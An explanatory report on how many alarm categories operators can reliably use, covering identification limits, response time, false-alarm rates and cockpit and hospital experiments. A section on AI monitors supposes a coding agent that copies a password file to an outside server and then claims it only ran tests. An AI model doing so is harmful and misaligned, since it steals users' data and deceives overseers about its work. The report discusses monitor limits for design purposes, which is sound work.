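# How Many Alarm Categories Human Operators Can Reliably Act On, and How to Design Them

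## Alarms, categories and the operator's task

An alarm is a signal to an operator that something needs a timely response. Air traffic controllers, nurses, chemical plant operators, network security analysts and people who monitor AI systems all depend on alarms. Designers sort alarms into categories so that operators don't have to work out each one afresh. An alarm category is a set of alarms that look or sound alike and require the same response. Adding categories gives operators more information, until they start to confuse, forget or disbelieve them. The number of categories at which this happens depends on what the operator has to do with each alarm.

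### One alarm, step by step

At an American en route centre, which handles aircraft between airports, a Minimum Safe Altitude Warning began to flash for an aircraft at 6,000 feet. The controller had seen many such warnings, because aircraft in parts of that airspace routinely fly below the minimum altitude for the area but above the minimum for their airway, where they are safe. The controller believed the minimum for this stretch of the airway was 6,000 feet and took the warning for "yet another erroneous alert". It was 6,400 feet, so the warning was correct. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, quote this account from 370 reports that controllers filed with a voluntary US safety reporting system between 2015 and 2020.

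The controller first had to notice the warning, and did so. The display system in en route centres flashes warnings silently, so a controller who is looking elsewhere can miss them.

The next step is to identify the alarm, which can take extra work. A former controller told Ruskin and colleagues that conflict alerts (two aircraft getting too close) and low-altitude alerts in the tower used to make the same beep, so controllers had to look at the display to tell them apart.

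The controller also had to rank the warning against other work. *Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people dealing with one fault took no action on another, preferring to finish the first. An operator can therefore notice and understand an alarm but delay acting on it.

The controller then had to judge whether the warning was true, and misjudged it. One cause was a wrong figure in memory, and the other was experience. Ruskin and colleagues cite an estimate that 91% of these warnings in en route centres need no intervention, so a controller who assumes that the latest one needs none would be right about nine times in ten.

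The last step was to act, in this case by radioing the pilot. Operators seldom fail at this step alone. An analysis of alarm response in process plants, published by the American chemical engineers' institute AIChE, divides the operator's work into detecting, diagnosing and responding, and attributes most failures to the first two. It is much less common for an operator to know what to do and then turn the wrong valve.

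In practice, the work is less orderly than a sequence of five steps. Stanton (1991), in *Alarm information in fault diagnosis*, used interviews, questionnaires and observation to identify six stages: observe, accept (acknowledge the alarm, usually by pressing something), analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. Control desk engineers told him that after a quick analysis they may ignore an alarm, watch it, try a superficial fix or investigate properly. Sometimes they try to clear it to see what happens. The stages are useful for design because they describe what operators do and say they do, but they are not a tested theory of how operators think.

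Stanton's example shows how much an operator may still have to do after correctly identifying an alarm. A pump is filling a tank from a storage vessel, and an alarm indicates that the pump has overheated. The alarm's meaning is plain, but the operator has to think of the four possible causes unaided: a faulty pump, an empty vessel, a blocked or leaking pipe, or a closed valve. The operator can stop the pump at once to save it, or look for the cause, find the valve closed, open it, and keep checking until the alarm can be reset.

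### Terms

The table sets out the basic vocabulary. The figures in its examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A signal telling an operator that something needs a timely response | A low-altitude warning flashes on a controller's display |
| Alarm category | A set of alarms that look or sound alike and call for the same response | All low-altitude warnings, whichever aircraft sets them off |
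| Priority level | A rank for how soon the operator must respond | "High": deal with this before any other task |
| Certainty level | A grade for how likely it is that an alarm is true | "Probable conflict" as against "possible conflict" |
| Threshold | The value above which a sensor or classifier raises an alarm | A tank alarm sounds above 90% full |
| Hit | The condition is present and the alarm sounds | The tank is overfilling and the alarm sounds |
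| Miss | The condition is present and no alarm sounds | The tank overflows in silence |
| False alarm | The alarm sounds and the condition is absent | A stuck float sets off the alarm in a half-empty tank |
| Base rate | The share of all monitored cases in which the condition is present | 2 flights in every 1,000 are too low, a base rate of 0.2% |
| Alarm fatigue | Slower or rarer responses after many alarms, most of them needing no action | A nurse takes longer to reach the bedside after a night of needless alarms |

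A fourth outcome, silence when nothing is wrong, is called a correct rejection. The terms "hit" and "miss" apply to people as well as machines, since an operator may miss an alarm that sounds.

The most important part of the definition of an alarm is that it requires a response. The consultancy exida's *Alarm Management* examines the process industry's definition phrase by phrase and concludes that a condition should not be an alarm if the operator does not need to respond promptly. A light showing that a pump has stopped on schedule is therefore status information, and so is a message meant for a maintenance technician. By this test, many of the sounds and flashing lights presented to operators should not be alarms.

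By definition, all alarms in a category must also call for the same response, but designers sometimes break this requirement. Stanton gives the example of an alarm reading "Oxygen in flue high/low". Too much oxygen and too little oxygen need different recovery strategies, so an operator who has read the message still does not know what to do. Under the definition above, this label covers two categories. Industrial standards also use terms that are easily confused with "category". OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms* sets out the vocabulary of the international standard IEC 62682, in which an alarm class is a group of alarms with common rules for testing, training and audit, while an alarm group is a set that belongs together on a display, such as all alarms from one process unit. The alarms in a class or group need not call for the same response.

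"False alarm" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because writers use it in two senses. Ruskin and colleagues reserve it for a signal given when nothing has crossed the threshold. When the threshold has been crossed but the operator need do nothing, they call the signal a nuisance alarm, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector or an aircraft descends fast towards a safe altitude at which its pilot already plans to level off. AIChE treats the two terms as synonyms. The distinction matters when reading statistics such as the 91% in the opening case, which counts warnings that needed no intervention. Many of those warnings correctly reported an aircraft below a set altitude, so an engineer would find no broken component. The effect on the controller is the same, since people learn from both kinds to expect that an alarm means nothing.

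Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers. Researchers divide operators' response to the resulting mix into compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is trusting that all is well when none does.

### Several questions about number

The question of how many alarm categories an operator can use could mean several things, and the answers come from different kinds of research.

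The number of alarm categories operators can use depends partly on how many signals they can tell apart. This is harder when they must name a signal heard or seen alone, with nothing to compare it with, a task called absolute identification. In the United States, the radar facilities that guide aircraft into and out of airports have a system with six alarm sounds. Ruskin and colleagues report that its conflict alert and its alarm for an aircraft entering airspace without notification both use a 1,600-hertz tone. The conflict alert alternates 60 milliseconds on with 60 off, and the other alarm alternates 130 on with 130 off. The difference is plain when the two are compared directly, but whether a busy controller can name either one alone is a question for laboratory experiments. In these, researchers present signals one at a time and count the errors.

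People can tell signals apart without remembering what they mean. A new nurse, for example, may hear that two alarms differ but not know which one is the ventilator. Experiments can test this memory by training people and then testing them, ideally again after a delay. Written messages remove much of the burden, so a plant can have a very large number of them without anyone memorising them. The limit on memory matters most when the signal is only a sound, colour or code.

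EEMUA, a British-based association of industrial equipment users, defines alarm priority as a ranking by severity and response time. Ruskin and colleagues propose four levels for air traffic control, from immediate danger down to equipment diagnostics such as a radar outage. Four levels are easy to memorise, but different people may not put the same alarm at the same level, and operators may not treat the levels differently. The main evidence on both points comes from control-room standards and the alarm records of working plants.

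An alarm's priority also doesn't indicate how likely the alarm is to be true. Under the four-level scheme, flight below the minimum vectoring altitude (the lowest at which a controller may steer an aircraft by radar) ranks as immediate danger. This closely resembles the opening case, where the warning concerned a grave hazard but usually needed no action. To show both priority and likelihood, a designer would need to display a certainty level next to the priority level, and Ruskin and colleagues suggest displaying the automation's confidence. But four priority levels and three certainty levels make twelve combinations, and if each looks different and calls for a different response, the operator has twelve categories to learn.

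How many alarms an operator can handle in an hour is a separate question from how many categories they can use, because even a single category can overwhelm someone if it sounds often enough. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console, on the grounds that an operator needs about ten minutes to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process start to recover. This reasoning is sensible, but some alarms take longer to deal with than others. An article from the control-system vendor Emerson cites industry publications that put the manageable maximum at 12 alarms an hour, twice the IChemE target, and adds that human-factors research is still needed to validate such figures. Simulations that present alarms to operators at different rates can supply some of that research. They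 are most relevant to alarm floods, which are periods when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them; the standard's example is more than ten in ten minutes.

The controller's case raises another question, which is how often an alarm must be true for people to keep acting on it. Evidence comes from laboratory experiments with deliberately unreliable alarms and from field studies in hospitals, where researchers can count alarms and watch the staff.

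Accident investigations trace the whole chain from signal to action under real pressure, which no experiment does. They are a poor source of numbers because nobody investigates the shifts on which the same alarm system worked well enough. Voluntary incident reports have the same weakness, as Ruskin and colleagues acknowledge, and their interviews covered only three former controllers. Such material can show that two alarms sharing a beep cause confusion, but not how many distinct beeps would be too many.

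These numbers are not interchangeable. Analysts who can learn ten labels may not be able to rank ten levels of urgency or answer ten alarms in 15 minutes.

### Sensor alarms and classifier alerts

Most of this research concerns alarms from sensors, which measure physical quantities such as pressure, altitude or blood oxygen. The alarm system compares each reading with a limit. A classifier is a program that assigns a label or score to a case using patterns learned from data. Here, "alert" means an alarm produced by a classifier. In IEC 62682, according to the OPC Foundation, an alert is instead something less urgent than an alarm, for the operator to evaluate when time allows.

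A monitor is a classifier or AI model that checks the behaviour of another AI system. For example, a monitor might read the actions of an AI coding agent and raise alerts labelled "data theft", "sabotage" and "deception". The agent might copy a password file to an outside server and then write in its summary that it only ran tests.

The designers chose those three labels and could have chosen five others. Engineers also choose the limits for sensors, but the quantity being measured, such as metres of liquid or degrees of heat, exists whatever they decide. No such quantity determines where sabotage ends and carelessness begins. The labels can also overlap. The agent's conduct is both data theft and deception, whereas a tank level cannot be too high and too low at once. If those two labels call for different responses, an operator who receives one of them may start on the wrong job, so designers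 of alert categories have to settle in advance how to handle overlaps.

Alarms about an agent's behavior are also harder to check than alarms in a process plant. AIChE recommends that operators compare an alarm with other process variables, such as the level in the upstream or downstream vessel after a low-flow alarm. Operators have no second instrument that measures deception, so they have to read what the agent did and judge it themselves, and a colleague may judge it differently. A failure of the monitor itself can also be hard to detect. Many industrial sensors send a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so a signal of 3.8 falls outside the expected range and can set off a bad-measurement alarm. A classifier that scores from 0 to 1 may give 0.9 to material unlike anything it was trained on, and the operator can't tell from the score that this has happened.

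Accuracy can also change when the threshold stays the same. Sensors drift, but a technician can recalibrate them against a reference. A classifier learns its patterns from past cases, and new cases can differ from those because the developer updates the coding agent, users start working in another language, or an attacker finds new wording. A monitor that was reliable may miss a new kind of misconduct a few months later. If the base rate shifts, the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) also changes, even if the classifier is as good at its task as before.

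The distinction between the two is not absolute, because a conflict alert also involves a prediction. On some curved approaches to parallel runways, aircraft head towards each other before turning safely away, and the software raises an alert because it projects their current courses forward. But that prediction is about positions in space, and the radar soon shows whether the aircraft turned, whereas an analyst who closes a "deception" alert as harmless may never find out whether that was right.

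Limits on telling signals apart and remembering their meanings should apply to classifier alarms much as they do to other alarms, since they depend on the person and the signal, whatever produced it. Findings about trust require more care to apply. A chemical plant operator can learn from experience which alarms to doubt, because the process usually shows within minutes whether an alarm was correct. Operators of classifiers often have to decide how much to trust an alarm without that feedback.

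## What theory predicts about telling signals apart and trusting them

An operator who hears an alarm has to recognise which one it is and decide whether to believe it. In the 1950s, psychologists studied recognition by treating the listener as a communication channel and measuring how much information got through. Their work is one source of the popular but only partly correct idea that people can cope with about seven of anything. Whether to believe an alarm depends on how often such alarms are true, which can be calculated from how good the detector is and how rare the danger is.

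### Measuring confusion in bits

Percentages of alarms correctly named are hard to compare across sets of different sizes, because naming 75% correctly is harder with twenty alarms than with four. Information theory measures performance on both sets in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Choosing among four takes two bits, choosing among eight takes three, and choosing among n equally likely alternatives takes log₂ n.

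To measure how much a listener takes in, an experimenter presents signals one at a time, many times each, and counts the answers in a table with a row for each signal and a column for each answer. Tan, Reed and Durlach (2010), in *Optimum Information Transfer Rates for Communication through Haptic and Other Sensory Modalities*, set out the standard calculation. For every cell, work out

(count ÷ all trials) × log₂ [(count × all trials) ÷ (row total × column total)]

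and add up the results. The sum is the transmitted information. Here is an invented case, in which an experimenter plays four alarm sounds 100 times each:

| Sound played | Answered "A" | Answered "B" | Answered "C" | Answered "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The cells for A and B each contribute 0.25 × log₂ 4, or 0.5 bits. Each of the four cells in the bottom right corner contributes 0.125 × log₂ 2, or 0.125 bits, so together they add another 0.5 bits. Empty cells add nothing. The total is 1.5 bits out of the 2 that went in. Raising 2 to the power of 1.5 converts this to about 2.8 categories. That fits the table, since the listener can identify A and B but can only guess between C and D.

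The measure can miss consistent mix-ups between alarms. As Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) point out in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, it captures how strongly answers are related to signals, whatever form the relationship takes. A nurse who always mistook the ventilator alarm for the pump alarm, and vice versa, would score as well as one who always identified both correctly. Designers therefore need to check the table of confusions as well as the total number of bits transmitted.

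### Pollack's tones and Miller's review

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes an experiment in which Irwin Pollack asked listeners to identify tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz by number and told them the right answer after each attempt. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. The information in the tones rose from 1 bit with two tones to 3.8 bits with fourteen. The information their answers gave about the tones kept pace only up to about 2 bits, then levelled off near 2.5. Miller called this limit the listener's channel capacity. It is equivalent to identifying about six tones without error (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7), and adding more tones does not raise it.

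Six is an upper bound, and Pollack's listeners made errors even with fewer tones. On this evidence, a designer who wants tones that operators will hardly ever confuse should use no more than four. Stewart and colleagues also list Pollack's experiment at 2.3 bits, which is closer to five tones than six. But Miller mentions musically trained people with absolute pitch who can name 50 or 60 pitches, and says he can't explain them.

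Miller then compared pitch with other attributes. The table gives a selection of his figures, with the bits converted to categories and rounded.

| What varies | Capacity in bits | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line (the harder of two versions) | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a pointer on a scale | 3.25 to 3.9 | 10 to 15 |

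Across everything he reviewed, the mean was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. The whole range was 3 to 15 categories, and he was impressed by how narrow this is for such different senses. The differences may matter more to a designer, because hue and position carry noticeably more information than pitch or loudness.

### Why wider spacing doesn't remove the limit

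Moving confusable tones further apart in frequency helps until people can tell neighbouring tones apart when they hear both, but very little after that. Pollack varied the frequency range by a factor of about 20, and the information transmitted barely changed. In a later experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe, listeners identified tones between 420 and 563 hertz about as well as tones between 363 and 652 hertz.

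The limit therefore comes from having to name a signal with nothing to compare it to, not from the ear. People can tell two neighbouring signals apart almost perfectly when those are the only two in the set, but they find them much harder to name when the set includes eight others. Signals at the ends of the range are affected least, partly because people can mistake them in only one direction. If the alarms in a set differ only in pitch, the highest and lowest tones are best used for the alarms that operators must not mistake.

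Researchers still disagree about what causes the limit. In some models it arises in perception, and in others it arises in choosing a response. In most models, people compare each signal with a long-term memory of how loud or high-pitched the signals in the set are. Stewart and colleagues argue that people keep no such memory and instead judge each signal by its difference from the previous one, using the feedback they received on that one. Part of their evidence is that people answer as if the current signal were closer to the previous one than it is. They report that this bias appears in every experiment of this kind they know of, except when performance is perfect.

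The dispute matters in practice because, if people judge each signal by comparing it with the last one, the laboratory limits are optimistic for isolated alarms. Participants in these experiments hear one signal soon after another and are usually told the right answer in between. A control room operator may wait an hour for the next alarm, and would then have very little to compare it with.

### Signals that differ in several ways

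People recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words, so a limit of six or seven can't apply to everything. Miller argued that people can do this because each face or word differs from others in many ways at once.

People can tell more signals apart when the signals vary in two dimensions instead of one, but they get less information than the sum of what each dimension gives alone. Listeners get 2.5 bits from pitch and 2.3 from loudness, but when Pollack varied both, they got 3.1 bits, less than the combined 4.8. People locating a dot in a square got 4.6 bits, enough to distinguish about 24 positions, compared with the 6.5 bits expected from two independent judgements of position.

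Listeners can convey far more information by judging many properties of a sound roughly than by judging one finely. Pollack and Ficks varied six properties: frequency, intensity, how often the sound was interrupted, the fraction of time it was on, its total duration and where it came from. Each property could take five values, which makes 15,625 possible sounds. Listeners rated every property separately, and together their ratings transmitted 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 categories. That is 1.2 bits per property, little more than a choice between "high" and "low". With eight properties that had only two values each, the ratings transmitted almost as much, 6.9 bits.

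These figures do not show that an operator could use 150 alarm sounds. The listeners gave six ratings for each sound but did not have to learn 150 names or responses.

An experiment by the psychologist Charles Eriksen, which Miller also reports, is easier to apply. People identified coloured squares that varied only in size, brightness or hue, and averaged about 2.7 bits, or about 6 categories. When all three varied together, so that each square had its own size, brightness and hue, the figure rose to 4.1 bits, or about 17 categories, although the signals contained no new information. The two American radar-room alarms that share a pitch differ only in the speed of their beeping. Giving one of them a different pitch as well should make it easier to name without adding to the number of alarms operators must learn.

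Signals that people already know well may escape the limit. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* compared line lengths with letters. As the set of lines grew, the lines became psychologically closer to each other, as expected if people divide a fixed capacity among them. Letters showed no such limit. Written alarm messages benefit from this because readers already know the words.

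### Whether practice raises the limit

For about fifty years, the accepted view was that practice hardly improves absolute identification. *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2009) reviews the older studies. In one, participants worked through 12,000 trials with six tones, for money, and improved by 8.5%. Robert Nosofsky, who studies absolute identification, practised with tones in a soundproof booth for days and barely improved.

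In 2004, Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues reported that three people practising with 30 line lengths had improved from 42% correct to 70%. Two of the three had co-written the paper, which is a reason to doubt the result. Dodds and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve paid volunteers over ten sessions. The volunteers gained about 0.8 bits, enough to multiply the number of categories by 1.7. They might have been measuring the lines against the edge of the screen, so the researchers tested another group in a dark room with pairs of dots instead of lines. That group learned more slowly but still gained 0.55 bits.

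*Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2010) reports results from a larger series. After about ten hours of practice, 22 of 58 people could identify more than nine signals, the top of Miller's "seven, plus or minus two", and the best reached 17.5. One possible explanation is that people perceive line lengths as varying in more than one way, as colours do, and learn to use this with practice. When 27 students rated how similar pairs of lines looked, their ratings fitted a single dimension, but the method could not rule out two.

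The gains from practice also depend on how the signals differ. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing Capacity*, found gains for the tilt of lines and the pitch of tones but not for loudness. So Miller's limit is less fixed than he thought, for some signals and some people. It is still a sensible basis for design, because most of the 58 participants did not get past nine even after ten hours of practice, and making sounds differ in several ways achieves as much without practice.

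### The other "seven"

Many people who cite Miller's seven are thinking of a different limit, the span of short-term memory, which is the number of items someone can repeat back after hearing them once. That span is also about seven for many kinds of material. Miller discussed both limits in the same article and called it a "fundamental mistake" to treat them as one process.

His argument is that memory span depends on the number of items and hardly at all on the information in each, whereas absolute identification has a ceiling in bits. If memory had a fixed capacity in bits, a person who can repeat seven decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, could hold about 23 bits and so repeat only two or three words of 10 bits each. People can repeat about five such words. They can also enlarge their memory span by regrouping items. One experimenter trained himself to repeat 40 binary digits by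 renaming them in groups as he heard them.

Memory span matters when several alarms arrive together and the operator has to remember the rest while dealing with one. It doesn't limit how many alarm categories a plant can have, because operators store the categories' meanings in long-term memory, which also holds the meanings of thousands of words.

### Choosing takes time

More categories may also slow the operator down. In 1952 W. E. Hick found that the time people take to respond rises with the logarithm of the number of equally likely alternatives, and Ray Hyman extended the result to unequal ones the next year. The Hick-Hyman law is

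reaction time = a + b log₂ n

where n is the number of alternatives, a is the time that seeing and moving take anyway, and b is the extra time per bit. (Hick himself used n + 1, to allow for not knowing whether a signal will come at all.) If a were 200 milliseconds and b 150, then two alternatives would take 350 milliseconds, four would take 500 and eight would take 650. Each doubling costs the same, so going from 16 categories to 32 adds no more delay than going from two to four.

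When some alternatives are more likely than others, average uncertainty replaces log₂ n. Four equally likely alarms carry 2 bits. If one of them accounts for 85% of all alarms and the others for 5% each, the average falls to about 0.85 bits and the average response gets faster, mostly because the common alarm dominates the average. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long an operator takes to respond to the rare alarms, which may be the ones that matter.

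The law also has exceptions. In experiments that Tan and colleagues review, people saw patterns on one to five light bulbs and pressed the matching keys. Reaction time rose from about 260 milliseconds with two possible patterns to about 410 with four, then stayed there up to 32. Each bulb had its own key under its own finger, and such a natural match may leave people little to choose. Eye movements are another exception. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection*, cite work showing that they take no longer when there are more possible targets. In the experiments behind *A model of the uncertainty effects in choice reaction time*, a substantial part of the delay came from choosing which part of the body should respond.

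These delays are all fractions of a second. They could matter to a pilot, but process-industry guidance allows about ten minutes for dealing with one alarm, so in most control rooms choice time is a weak reason for having fewer categories.

### How many alarms are true

An operator can recognise an alarm perfectly and still not know whether to believe it. The probability that the alarm is true can be calculated from three quantities. The hit rate h is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless cases that set it off. The base rate p is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

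Take one case at random. The probability that it is dangerous and sets off the alarm is h × p. The probability that it is harmless and sets off the alarm is f × (1 − p). Every alarm is one or the other, so the share of alarms that are true, the positive predictive value, is

PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one case in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless cases, which is 999. The operator gets 1,094 alarms, of which 95 (8.7%) are true.

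Only 8.7% of such a detector's alarms are true, though its 1% false-alarm rate makes it easy to misread as 99% reliable. That rate is a share of harmless cases, which outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1. Because of this imbalance, catching every dangerous case would raise the share of true alarms only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The same detector would also reach 49% where one case in a hundred is dangerous, and 91% where one in ten is. A supplier's test on a sample with plenty of dangerous cases can therefore give a very misleading idea of what operators will see.

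Silence from the same detector is far more trustworthy than an alarm. It stays silent in 98,906 of the 100,000 cases, and only 5 of those, about one in 20,000, are dangerous. These numbers give an operator good grounds for reliance but poor grounds for compliance, although the five misses may be the most harmful cases.

Each alarm category has its own hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate, and so its own positive predictive value. Operators who distrust one category may therefore have good reason to trust another from the same system.

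### Moving the threshold

Signal detection theory describes how raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but increases misses. It assumes that every case produces a score, and that dangerous cases tend to score higher than other cases, with some overlap. The table shows how false alarms and misses change as the threshold rises for the detector above, given 100,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous. It assumes that the scores for dangerous cases and for other cases follow bell curves of equal width.

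| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| As above | 95 | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| High | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| Very high | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

The best row depends on which errors the designer can accept. If most alarms must be true, the system will miss 40 dangers in 100. Allowing only a single miss gives the operator about fifty alarms for each true one. Improving both columns requires a detector that better separates dangerous cases from safe ones, or a second source of evidence.

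Individual alarms also vary widely around these averages. With the threshold in the second row, a case that only just sets off the alarm has about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, while a case with a very high score is almost certainly dangerous. A plain alarm sounds the same for both. The theoretical argument for certainty levels is that they would let operators believe the strong alarms without having to believe the weak ones.

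### When ignoring an alarm is the rational choice

Suppose that responding to an alarm costs c, in time or disruption, whether or not the alarm is true, and that responding to a true one prevents a loss L. If a share q of alarms is true, each response prevents a loss of qL on average. Responding is worthwhile only when qL is greater than c, or

q > c / L

When q is 8.7%, responding is worthwhile only if neglecting a true alarm does more than 11.5 times as much harm as responding. If a response takes five minutes and neglecting a true alarm leads to 40 minutes of cleanup, the ratio is only 8, so the operator does better to ignore the alarm. But the operator should respond every time if neglecting a true alarm would kill a patient, even though more than nine in ten responses will be to false alarms.

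The low-altitude warning at the American en route centre is similar to the case of the patient who died. Most such warnings need no intervention, but a radio call takes seconds and ignoring a real danger could mean losing an aircraft, so the low odds of a real problem don't by themselves justify ignoring a warning.

Operators can usually check an alarm before deciding whether to respond fully. In the example with 40 minutes of cleaning up, suppose a one-minute look at the display settles whether the alarm is true. Operators would lose an average of about 3.5 minutes per alarm by ignoring every alarm, 5 by responding fully to every alarm, and about 1.4 by looking first and responding only to true alarms. Checking can therefore be worthwhile even when responding fully to every alarm is not, provided that the check is quick and gives a clear answer. Designers can make alarms more useful by making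 them easier to check, even if they cannot make them more accurate.

The calculation depends on whose interests it counts. The operator is the one interrupted, but the loss from an unanswered alarm usually falls on a patient, a passenger or the company. An operator with six other jobs waiting may reasonably set c much higher than a manager would, and so stop answering alarms that the organisation wants answered.

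It also assumes that operators know q. In practice they have to estimate it from experience, and a short run of alarms can mislead them. When 8.7% of alarms are true, there is a 16% chance that the next 20 will all be false. After such a run, an operator may conclude that the alarm is broken, even though nothing about it has changed. Experiments are needed to show how people actually respond to false alarms.

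### What the theories leave out

In absolute identification experiments, the label is usually the signal's place in order, so the lowest tone is "1" and the next is "2". Alarm sounds have meanings such as "low oxygen", which the operator has to learn and then remember, possibly for months without hearing the alarm. Neither channel capacity nor the Hick-Hyman law accounts for operators forgetting these meanings, or for any advantage of a sound that suggests its own meaning.

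The participants also had no other tasks. A nurse hears the alarm while drawing up a drug or talking to a relative, and may not have enough attention for a judgement that is easy in a quiet booth. The formula for responding can represent other work as a higher cost, but it does not account for an operator who never notices the alarm.

Miller's figures also come from people who could take as long as they liked to answer. Time pressure can change the results drastically, depending on how people respond. Tan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified numerals by saying them or by pressing assigned keys. At one numeral a second, the key presses transmitted about 80% of the available information. At three a second, they transmitted 10%, while spoken answers still transmitted about 80%. The numerals were equally legible to both groups, so the loss came from having too little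 time to turn a recognized numeral into the right key press.

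## Experiments on identifying alarm signals

Pollack's listeners only had to number tones, but pilots have to learn that an intermittent horn is the take-off warning. Experiments with real alarm sounds show how quickly people learn these meanings and which sounds they confuse. Learning speed varies widely. Untrained listeners have learned ten cockpit warnings within an hour, while experienced nurses have failed to master eight short melodies in two sessions.

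### Ten cockpit warnings

By the early 1980s, some airliners had as many as sixteen warning sounds. Pilots complained that the sounds were too loud and confusing, and they misidentified some when researchers played them recordings of the warnings on their own aircraft. *Guidelines for Auditory Warning Systems on Civil Aircraft* (Patterson, 1982), written for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, reports an experiment on whether such sounds are inherently hard to learn or just badly designed.

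Patterson and a colleague recorded 54 warnings on seven aircraft and chose ten that sounded as different from each other as possible, while keeping the usual meaning of each kind of sound. The ten included a ringing bell for fire, a horn for take-off, a siren for a disconnected autopilot, and a noise like a clucking chicken for the glide slope (the path down to the runway). They evened out the loudness so that listeners couldn't use it as a clue, and edited some recordings to make them more distinctive.

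Twenty people who were new to the sounds learned them by one of two methods. The methods gave similar results, and Patterson's detailed figures come from the ten people whose method produced slightly more errors. In each trial, a listener first heard all ten sounds in random order while a screen showed the name of each, then heard them again without that prompt and typed the first letter of each name. A list of the names stayed in view, so the listener only had to remember which name went with which sound. Each trial took just under three minutes, and listeners repeated trials until they got every answer right.

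| Point in the experiment | Warnings correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|
| First trial | just under 4 |
| Three trials later | about 7 |
| Nine trials after that | about 9 |
| A week later, before any retraining | 7.1 |
| First trial of retraining | 9 |
| 45 minutes after retraining | 8.9 |

Listeners learned the first seven warnings in about 11 minutes but needed another 25 for the next two. All ten listeners eventually learned all ten warnings. A week later they had forgotten almost three of them, but a single trial restored most of what they had lost. Patterson concluded that warning sounds are not inherently difficult to learn, though learning more than seven takes appreciably more effort. He expected larger sets to need more refresher training. The one-week interval was short, since a crew may not hear some warnings for years.

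Some sounds were much harder to identify than others. In the first session, listeners identified the fire bell correctly 98% of the time but the take-off horn only 59% of the time. They most often mistook the horn for the autopilot siren, and they also mistook the siren for the horn. The two are easy to tell apart when played one after the other, because the siren sweeps upwards in pitch and the horn does not. But both repeat two and a half times a second, and Patterson attributes the confusion to people paying more attention to a sound's rhythm than to its tone when they hear it alone.

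The same explanation covers most of the other confusions. Listeners confused two continuous sounds of quite different pitch. They also confused three sounds that seem to beat about six times a second, although one was a shrill whistle and another a series of thumps. The exception is that they confused the overspeed warning (commonly called the clacker) with the glide-slope warning (the clucker), even though the overspeed warning repeats three times as fast.

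### Six warnings and two attention sounds

Patterson recommended up to six sounds for emergencies that need immediate action, each with its own meaning, plus two general sounds to attract attention. One general sound would signal an abnormal condition, which a recorded voice would then name. The industry plan that Patterson worked from allowed for about ten such conditions. The other, softer sound would mean only that the crew should look at their displays when convenient. Crews would therefore learn eight sounds but could receive at least sixteen different messages, because a voice or screen would give the details after a general sound.

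He expected this set to be reliable if the sounds had distinctive rhythms as well as tones, more important warnings sounded more urgent, and a clear recorded voice backed up each sound with a key word.

The experiment provides only limited support for the recommended number, six. Its listeners learned existing cockpit sounds without a voice to help them, so it did not test the recommended set or vary any of the three conditions. Patterson also wrote in his main text that learning slows at seven warnings, but in the appendix on the experiment he put the point at four to six. He thought the industry plan's recommended maximum of four immediate-action sounds was too cautious, because beginners had learned seven so easily.

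Patterson warned that the results "cannot be directly applied to the situation on the flight-deck". Patterson (1990) added in *Auditory warning sounds in the work environment* that beginners confuse the sounds far more often than flight crews could be expected to. In other ways, the sounds were easier to identify in the experiment than they would be in flight, because the listeners wore headphones, had nothing else to do and heard a set of sounds chosen for its variety.

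Patterson still advised a limit of about six in 1990, but by then he and his colleagues had built a set of ten warnings with distinct rhythms for the Sea King helicopter. Helicopter pilots learned this set, and Patterson reports that its warnings were much harder to confuse than those in airliners. He gives no figures, and pilots may learn warnings better than beginners do. Even so, six is better understood as the number of arbitrary sounds people learn easily than as the most they can learn.

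### What hospital staff recognise

Hospitals had a much larger problem. Patterson estimated that a six-patient intensive care ward could have more than 60 relevant warning sounds, because the equipment around each bed might have ten or more. To save money, manufacturers mostly used high tones that differed only in pitch and loudness, which people remember poorly.

Clinical staff failed to identify most of the alarms they were tested on in studies cited by *Re-Sounding Alarms* (Foley, Anderson and Schutz, 2020). Nurses identified 39% and anaesthetists 33%. The paper does not give the number of sounds in each test, so it is unclear how many alarms the staff knew. A nurse who identified 39% of the alarms would know about twelve if the test had 30, which is more than Patterson's listeners had to learn, but only about four if it had ten.

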